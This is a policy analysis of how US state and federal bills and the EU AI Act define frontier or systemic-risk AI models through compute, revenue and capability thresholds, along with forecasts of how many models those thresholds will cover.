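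Suppose the line for "frontier AI" moves with the best models, and the best models of four successive years score 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a test of some hazardous skill. A model that scores 60 is frontier AI in the second year but not in the third, though it would give an attacker the same help as before. A fixed line at 60 would keep covering that model, along with every later one that reached 60. The fixed category would therefore grow, and after a few years may cover most of the industry, while the moving category stays small.

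There is a reasonable case for defining frontier AI relative to other models, because people understand the newest models' abilities least and defenders have had some time to adapt to the older ones. But a relative test measures a model's rank, which is only loosely connected to its danger. The 2014 pause on pathogen research had a comparable weakness, since it compared a modified virus only with its starting strain.

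A company also has trouble applying a relative test because it cannot see its rivals' unreleased models. That is tolerable in a voluntary pledge, since a company will presumably apply its framework to its own best model anyway. Legislators who wanted to impose fines looked for a numerical threshold instead.

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of "covered models" to assess risks and adopt safeguards, with outside audits, before releasing them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would also have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Because these duties were so heavy, the definition of a covered model became one of the disputed parts of the bill.

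The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The performance test could therefore cover models trained with less compute, and its standard would stay at the 2024 level as the field advanced.

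If better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every year, then by 2027 a developer could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using 1.25 × 10^25. The Senate's version would still have covered the new model, although its training used only an eighth of the threshold.

The performance test would have been awkward to apply, though. Few if any models in 2024 had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer would have had to forecast the benchmark scores of a model it had not yet trained and compare them with the scores of a model that perhaps nobody had tested.

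The Assembly removed the performance test and added a condition that training must cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. The Institute for Law & AI attributes the amendments to pressure from stakeholders who argued that the bill would stifle innovation. Start-up investors, including Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, campaigned against the bill for that reason.

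The cost floor would have excluded nothing at first, because 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. It would have excluded more training runs as computing became cheaper. If a run of 10^26 operations cost $120 million in 2024 and prices fell by a quarter each year, the same run would cost about $28 million in 2029, and a developer could then use about 3.5 × 10^26 operations before reaching the floor.

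According to a summary by the California Legislature, a state agency would have updated the definition every year from 2027, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. The final text would have let the agency change the compute thresholds, but only a new statute could have changed the $100 million threshold.

### The veto and the replies to it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public, but he objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to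 even the most basic functions of a large system.

Wiener replied that Newsom, in his veto message, had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. That was a fair criticism. Many of the bill's opponents had said that it covered too much, and some of them publicly thanked Newsom for a veto he had justified partly by saying it covered too little.

Legislators had also made Newsom's objection easier to raise by amending the bill to remove the performance test. The test would have covered small models that performed as well as large ones, though not specialised models that scored poorly on general benchmarks. Without it, the bill depended on size and cost alone, as Newsom complained.

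Newsom was right that a cheap model can be dangerous, but that is not a strong reason to have no law. He had no broader bill to sign instead, and a rule that misses some hazards can still catch others. He could have defended the veto more easily by pointing to the bill's duties, which were severe if the threshold picked out the wrong models.

### SB 53 and the $500 million line

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations that he had criticised and imposes no mandatory duties on smaller models, but it changed the burden on the developers it covers. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) reported that state legislators had shifted their bills from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

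Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* sets out the duties that SB 53 places on two groups of companies. Any developer of a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of at least $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law does not require any particular test, and no official weighs a model's benefits against its risks before release.

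The bill was broader a few months earlier, but legislators narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", according to the California State Assembly (2025). They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Instead, California's Department of Technology recommends changes, which the Legislature can ignore.

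A revenue threshold spares firms that could not afford a compliance department, but revenue, like spending, is a weak indicator of hazard. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing on sale would owe California a transparency report if it trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. A company with $600 million in sales that trained an identical model would owe the full framework as well.

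SB 53 also counts compute differently from SB 1047, adding the compute used in the original training run to that used in any later modifications. The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule had left unclear whether to combine the two. Read literally, SB 53 seems to make a small firm a frontier developer if it downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adjusts it slightly for its own customers. SB 1047 had avoided this problem by covering a modified model only if the modification itself used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

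California's law encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below its threshold, but does not require it. New York's version of the law has no such provision.

### How New York adopted California's definition

The RAISE Act, which New York's Legislature passed in June 2025, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The act also covered a model that a developer had made by *knowledge distillation* from a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, which gives it much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

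If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, $5 million pays for 5 × 10^24, a twentieth of the threshold. The clause therefore covered models far below the compute threshold. It required no capability test, because coverage depended on what a model was derived from.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the Legislature would rewrite it. Her amendments, which brought the act close to California's text, became law in March 2026. They removed the $100 million floor, so the category now includes any foundation model above 10^26 operations. They also removed the distillation clause, so a distilled model now counts only if it passes 10^26 operations itself.

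The amendments also changed which companies have the main duties. New York's original act gave them to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, while the amended act gives them to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The imaginary laboratory with rich investors and no sales would have had the full duties under the original act but would avoid most of them under the amended one.

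Companies now have a single definition for two large states. Gluck found that the two laws have the same scope, apart from a couple of qualifiers. New York covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities engaged in academic research. The drawback is that neither law covers models outside the shared definition.

### Illinois and the federal bills

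Illinois followed with SB 315, and by October 2026 all three states had enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the Illinois law as similar to the other two, except that only Illinois requires third-party audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups bills in Michigan and Massachusetts with these laws.

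Another Illinois bill, SB 3261, acknowledges the main weakness of such laws. Its findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed. Newsom had given almost the same prediction as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, but the Illinois drafters treated it as a reason to begin with the largest models and return to the others later.

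Members of Congress kept the compute threshold but changed the company test in the mid-2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The state laws apply a revenue test only to large developers. The draft would have required even an ordinary "frontier developer" to have more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It set the line for large developers at $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A company with no revenue could therefore have trained a model of any size without becoming a frontier developer.

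The next version closed that gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, drafted in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, makes any company that trains a model above the compute threshold a frontier developer. (The printed bill has a multiplication sign between the 10 and the 26, which gives a threshold of 260 operations. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) has the intended 10^26.) Two higher tiers depend on money over the preceding three years:

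- a large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI;
- a very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

Counting spending means that a heavily funded laboratory is covered sooner than it would be under California's revenue threshold. This is also close to the test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. But a company must meet both conditions, so one with $4 billion in revenue and $20 billion in AI spending stays in the middle tier.

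Very large developers, the top tier, must hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether they have reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. California and New York do not require this kind of benefit-risk assessment. Under the July bill, whether a model received one would depend on its developer's accounts.

The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, and would require a review every two years of whether an increase is warranted. In setting the thresholds, the official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are a reason to lower a compute threshold, which only Congress could do. Under an earlier, stricter federal bill from 2025, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but only a joint resolution of Congress could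 bring it into effect, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the FRONTIER Act for keeping today's technical safety standards out of the statute. It also warned that frontier models might stop being the right thing to regulate, since controls on them don't cover later customisation. The same argument applies to the bill's compute threshold, which is in the statute and can only rise.

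| Text | Term | Test | Number | Who is covered | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Frontier model | Exceeds the best existing models | None | Companies that join the forum | The forum |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Frontier AI | Matches or exceeds "today's" best models | None | Nobody, in law | The governments that signed |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Frontier AI | Matches or exceeds the best models | None | Companies that signed | The companies that signed |
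| SB 1047, final text, 2024 (vetoed) | Covered model | Compute and training cost | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of covered models | A state agency for the compute; the Legislature for the cost |
| SB 53, 2025 | Frontier model | Compute, then company revenue | 10^26 operations; $500 million for the main duties | Frontier developers; large ones more heavily | The Legislature, on a department's advice |
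| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Frontier model | As in SB 53, with a link to New York | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, except universities' academic research | The Legislature; regulators write implementing rules |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (bill) | Frontier model | Compute, then revenue and AI spending | 10^26 operations; $50 million and $1 billion; $5 billion and $10 billion | Three tiers of developer | An Under Secretary, upwards only; otherwise Congress |

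The EU uses a lower compute threshold, 10^25 FLOP, and only as a presumption. The federal government's pre-release review uses a classified test of cyber capability instead of compute.

### The bills of late 2026

In November and December 2026, members of Congress put forward three stronger proposals. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline and then a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

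A badly drawn definition would have more serious consequences under these bills than under SB 53. SB 53 requires a developer wrongly caught by the threshold to publish some documents. Under the MONITOR Act, that developer would need approval before releasing its model, while a developer wrongly left out would need none. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff promises oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". That phrase equates the most advanced AI with the most dangerous, as the Seoul definition tends to.

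The SAFE AI Act would go further, with government evaluators testing models before a developer used them internally as well as before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on the inputs to frontier development. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three because it deals directly with AI systems that improve themselves, but they note that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

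A limit on capability growth is another relative test, but it compares a company's next model with its last one instead of with its competitors' best. It could therefore apply to a developer that trails the leaders but is catching up fast, provided the developer met the bill's definition of a frontier developer. The regulator would also have to measure how quickly capabilities had grown, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires of anyone.

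California may legislate again before Congress does. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report, commissioned by Newsom and published in November, that calls for giving the state power to cap self-improvement by AI systems and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who defended NIH's classification of the EcoHealth grants when he was HHS secretary, has said he will work with the Legislature on the report's recommendations starting in January 2027.

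## How does the EU decide that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk?

The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, combines a relative test like the one in the Seoul commitments with a compute threshold like those in the US statutes. Its strictest rules for AI models apply to those as capable as the best available. Crossing the threshold counts as evidence that a model is that capable, though the developer can dispute this. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also apply these rules to capable models that the threshold misses.

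The act's name for this category is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A *provider* is a company or other body that puts a model on the EU market under its own name. The provider of a model in this category must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Providers of other general-purpose models mostly have to supply documents.

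### Which models are general-purpose

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers cannot easily check a model against that wording, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

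The act's preamble mentions models with at least a billion parameters. The Commission chose 10^23 floating-point operations because developers usually need about that much compute to train a model of that size when they have plenty of data. Compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, reports that the draft proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure because the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and research nonprofits, and it thought these models unrepresentative of those the act should cover.

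When the indicative test and the definition give different results, the definition applies. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech passes the test because it produces text, but it isn't general-purpose because it does only one task. An unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose. Weather models aren't general-purpose at any size, whereas Biden's order would have required developers to report the largest ones.

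### "High-impact capabilities" and the presumption

According to the European Commission's web page *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to them. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

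That wording could have been as ambiguous as "today's" in the Bletchley Declaration, but the European Commission has said that it reads the phrase as a level of capability that it expects to change as models improve.

Under Article 51, the EU also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, unless its provider shows otherwise. *Recital 111*, in the act's preamble, explains this choice by describing compute as one of the relevant approximations for capability at the time. It adds that the full range of a model's abilities might become clear only after its release. It calls the threshold "initial" and says officials should adjust it and supplement it with benchmarks.

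Legally, the compute threshold is only evidence that a model belongs in the category. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the best models would be in the category without any decision by the Commission, but in practice it might well go unnoticed. When the Commission issued the guidelines, it had not yet specified the tools for measuring high-impact capabilities, and it interpreted the duty to notify as depending on compute alone. The threshold therefore largely determines which models come to regulators' attention, much as the 10^26 threshold did under Biden's order.

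### What counts towards the total

The 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to cumulative compute, including compute used before release to make the model more capable. The preamble's examples are the main training run (*pre-training*), the generation of artificial training data, and fine-tuning. This settles one uncertainty that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about compute thresholds. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the main run, 1.5 × 10^24 to generate artificial data and 1 × 10^24 for fine-tuning, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the presumption applies even though the main run alone is below the threshold.

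Providers have to estimate total training compute before the main run starts and keep checking it afterwards. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to make the estimate, from the hardware used or from the model's parameters. It also examines the harder problem of how officials could detect undeclared training runs. The study is part of the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published in October 2025.

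The Commission treats anything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that a smaller variant made from a larger general-purpose model therefore still counts as general-purpose. New York's amended RAISE Act is narrower, since a distilled model must pass the compute threshold on its own.

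Under a separate Commission rule, anyone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original was in the systemic-risk category, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too. This rule avoids the problem that California's SB 53 seems to create for small firms that adjust very large open-weight models.

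The one-third rule can produce odd results. If the original model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a modifier becomes a provider only by using more than 10^26. If the modifier does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the 10^25 threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24, which is 30 times lower. The rule also seems to leave a gap just below the threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but the second company does not become the model's provider because it added less than a third of the original compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the test, and presents it as a rule for the future.

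### Open-weight models on each side of the line

Some providers of open-weight models have fewer duties if their models are not classed as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they need not write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies building on their models, or appoint a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

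To qualify for this exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and release the model under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission excludes licences that allow only research use, or that require a further licence once a product exceeds a certain number of users. Providers who charge for access do not qualify either.

| Type of general-purpose model | Closed | Free and open-source |
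|---|---|---|
| Without systemic risk | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary, EU representative if based abroad | Copyright policy and training-data summary |
| With systemic risk | All of these, plus risk assessment, evaluation, incident reports and cybersecurity | The same as for a closed model |

The EU would presume that an open-weight model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, poses systemic risk. The short-lived US AI Diffusion Rule instead exempted open-weight models of any size.

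### Arguing against the presumption

A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, and can argue in the same notification that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider has to show that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced.

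The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments have to call the presumption of systemic risk "manifestly" into question. The European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecast results if the model is unfinished, and strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size and training data. It will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should have an easier case than one whose model used 2 × 10^26.

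A provider cannot avoid the classification by pointing to safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model whose risks its provider has reduced still poses those risks, and the provider has to keep managing them. Biden's order also covered models whose developers had added safeguards. The act lets a provider argue on other grounds that a model with high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk, but the guidelines give no example of such an argument succeeding.

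The duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. It can reverse that decision if the facts change substantially or the provider's information proves misleading.

The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. A model that was among the best in 2025 may be ordinary by 2027, but Article 52 contains no express procedure for removing it from the systemic-risk category on that ground. The comparison therefore seems to matter more for adding models to the category than for removing them.

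### Designation below the line

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the act's list of designation criteria, begins with the number of parameters, the training data, the compute and the types of input and output. The act's preamble adds the number of users. In its answers to common questions about the act, the Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

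This partly answers Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a small model may be as dangerous as a large one. But a designated model must be general-purpose and have capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A small model that is very good at one dangerous task and poor at everything else would probably not qualify.

Designation takes effect when the Commission informs the provider. The provider can ask for reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. In that case, the provider's duties apply from the date the model first met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

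### Accuracy against certainty

A rebuttable presumption can be more accurate than a fixed threshold. Suppose 40 models exceed 10^25 FLOP, but only 15 are among the most advanced. A fixed threshold would impose the extra duties on all 40, 25 of them needlessly. If providers of 20 of those 25 dispute the presumption and the Commission accepts 18 of their arguments, needless reviews fall to 7. But the Commission might also mistakenly exempt one of the 15, a hazardous model that a fixed threshold would have caught.

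Rebuttal can only remove models from the systemic-risk category, while designation can add dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Together they could reduce both wrongful inclusions and omissions, provided that officials judge individual cases well.

A provider above the threshold knows that the duties apply to it until the Commission decides otherwise, so it loses little of the certainty that a fixed line would give. Designation creates more uncertainty, because a provider below the threshold cannot rule it out.

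Both procedures take a lot of work. For each rebuttal, officials must read a technical file, hear the provider before rejecting its arguments, and give reasons for their decision. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so twenty disputes would be a heavy load. Providers may also hesitate to file a rebuttal, since they would have to collect evidence that their products trail their competitors'.

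Rebuttal is also a poor remedy for an outdated threshold. If most models above 10^25 FLOP were ordinary, most of their providers would have a good case for rebuttal, and those cases would no longer fit the word "exceptionally". Changing the threshold once would take much less work than deciding each case.

### Pressure to change the number

The Commission can change the threshold by *delegated act*, a measure that amends specified parts of a law without new legislation. Article 51 directs it to do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. Unlike the official in the July version of the US FRONTIER Act, the Commission can move the threshold in either direction.

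Of the two trends that Article 51 mentions, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it. More efficient hardware lets the leading companies use more compute for the same money, so the most advanced models will tend to be larger. Forecasts that many more models will cross 10^25 are another reason to raise the threshold, if the category is to stay small.

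In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which providers can follow to comply with the AI Act, say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They thought the 10^25 compute threshold might have been appropriate when it applied to a handful of models, but warned that it might soon no longer be. Lexis+ cites Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's Large 2 had already crossed it.

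Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews of the threshold, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. Other studies in the JRC's collection look for measures that could supplement compute:

- Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) combine scores from several areas of ability, such as logical reasoning, into a single measure of generality.
- Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, considers tests of safety.
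- Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a way to take account of a model's *reach*, the number of people who use it. A mediocre model with hundreds of millions of users could do widespread harm that neither compute nor a capability test would predict.

These external studies do not bind the European Commission. In a question-and-answer document, the Commission says it could adjust the threshold or add others so that the rule keeps singling out the most advanced models. MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* lists three Commission priorities for 2026, none of which would change the threshold: procedural rules for general-purpose models, *regulatory sandboxes* (supervised settings for testing AI systems) and the AI Office's role in market surveillance.

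### The position since enforcement began

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce these rules. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents and access to models, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

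The threshold was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July 2026, two years after the act came into force. The European Commission's 30 July announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), mentions no planned change to the threshold, no successful rebuttal and no designation. A provider may nevertheless have won an exemption, because the Commission could have accepted its arguments without announcing it.

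Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The office must therefore have a working view of which providers those are. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the category, subject to trade secrets, but the July announcement did not mention one. Without that list, outsiders cannot check whether the office is classifying models correctly.

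## Does training compute pick out the models that matter?

The thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in US state laws work only if training compute is a good enough guide to danger, which researchers disagreed about in 2024. Evidence since then supports the critics' claim that the thresholds miss a lot, but also the defenders' narrower claim that nobody has found a better measure that developers can apply before training starts.

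### The dispute in 2024

Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for using training compute to select models for review in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They relied on *scaling laws*, the regular relationship researchers have found between a model's training compute and its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. More compute lowers loss, models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or rely on them when they fail. Because compute is only loosely related to harm, they recommended using it only as an "initial filter". Developers would have to report and test any model above the threshold, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed.

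They conceded that risk estimates and capability tests indicate danger better than training compute does. They still preferred compute because a developer can estimate it before training, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without learning the developer's secrets.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main evidence was that small models kept overtaking large ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. Hooker also argued that researchers had been poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26. Some harms that grow with scale, such as toxic text and the leaking of memorised private data, appeared far below either threshold.

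Hooker's examples of small models beating larger ones are weaker evidence than they look, because a model with fewer parameters can take more compute to train. By the usual formula (6 × parameters × training tokens), a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 176 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^23. The winners were also mostly newer, so the examples partly show that methods improve with time, which Heim and Koessler accepted. Her stronger point is that nobody can predict how fast methods will improve, or therefore how quickly a fixed threshold will go out of date.

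Part of this dispute is about what should happen to a model above the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that requiring companies to register a model does little harm even if compute is a poor proxy, but that rules about which models a company may deploy need careful cost-benefit analysis. By that reasoning, compute is an adequate trigger for California's SB 53 but would be a poor one for the MONITOR Act.

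### How many models cross the threshold

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models such thresholds will cover. They started with the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate averages the 6.3-fold growth in past training compute with a forecast of 3.4-fold, which they weighted three times as heavily. They assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for release in 2027 and 2028.

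Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90% of the compute, and those in the next tenfold band used about 9%. The pattern had been similar since 2017, so they assumed it would continue. They drew models at random from each band until the compute ran out, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives their median forecasts of the cumulative number of models, with 90% ranges in brackets.

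| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning ran their forecasting model on 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell within its 90% range. This is a weak test because the data they used to fit it included those years. Their database also contains only well-known AI models, so the true numbers could be higher. But the EU would regulate fewer than 165 models, because some will never reach the European market.

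Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar figure with a different method, first estimating the size of the largest training run and then the number of models close to that size. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training, so a regulator who counted such variants separately would have a longer list.

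Counts of existing models are less certain than these forecasts make them look. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025, and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. Eight of the 33 have no numerical estimate. For others, Epoch inferred the compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. The public mostly has to guess, so Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can verify training compute depends on the cooperation of chip owners.

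A compute threshold can cover many models without being over-inclusive. Thanks to better methods, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028 will probably be more capable than GPT-4, which took about 2.1 × 10^25. If GPT-4 deserved scrutiny in 2023, the newer model presumably will too, unless defenders have adapted or experience has shown that models of that strength do little harm. Heim and Koessler would raise the threshold if such models proved to do little harm. Otherwise the problem is staffing, since 165 models would be nearly five for each of the 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit.

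### Tying the threshold to the largest model

Kumar and Manning also examined a "frontier-connected" threshold. A regulator would regularly look up the largest training run so far, for example every three months, and cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. They expect this rule to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of roughly 6 to 35. This count stays steady because the distribution of compute near the top has been fairly steady. In contrast, their medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 alone.

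Hooker's own proposal is similar. She would set the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year and replace compute with an index of several measures.

Keeping the workload steady means raising the threshold however dangerous the models below it are. In Epoch's median scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, and the threshold grows with it. If better methods also make each FLOP three times as productive every year, the effective compute of models just under the threshold grows about 14-fold a year. In a couple of years, the rule would exempt models far stronger than any it covers now.

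Under a relative threshold, one company's spending can also exempt its rivals' models from review. Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok-3, released in February 2025, with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold set at a tenth of that would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than Epoch's estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. New models the size of those two would have escaped review because xAI had bought more chips, even though they were no safer. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between an absolute and a relative threshold depends on whether danger comes from absolute compute or from closeness to the frontier. For misuse, a model's absolute ability probably matters more.

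### Better algorithms and better data

Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that first took 10^26 FLOP then takes 10^26 / 3^t after *t* years. That reaches 10^25 when 3^t = 10, so

t = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

A developer who reached the ability in January 2025 would have used training compute at the US threshold. By early 2027, a competitor could reach the same ability with a tenth of that compute. That amount is far below California's threshold, and the compute needed would soon fall below the EU's as well.

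The threefold rate is only an assumption. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's public model designs with each year's public datasets from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made compute 12.0 times as productive over the period, and better designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold saving in compute takes 3.6 years instead of 2.1. But their runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, and only published methods, so the leading companies may well be moving faster.

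In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. The figures are for log-perplexity, another name for loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is about as unsure of the next token as someone choosing among four equally likely options. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

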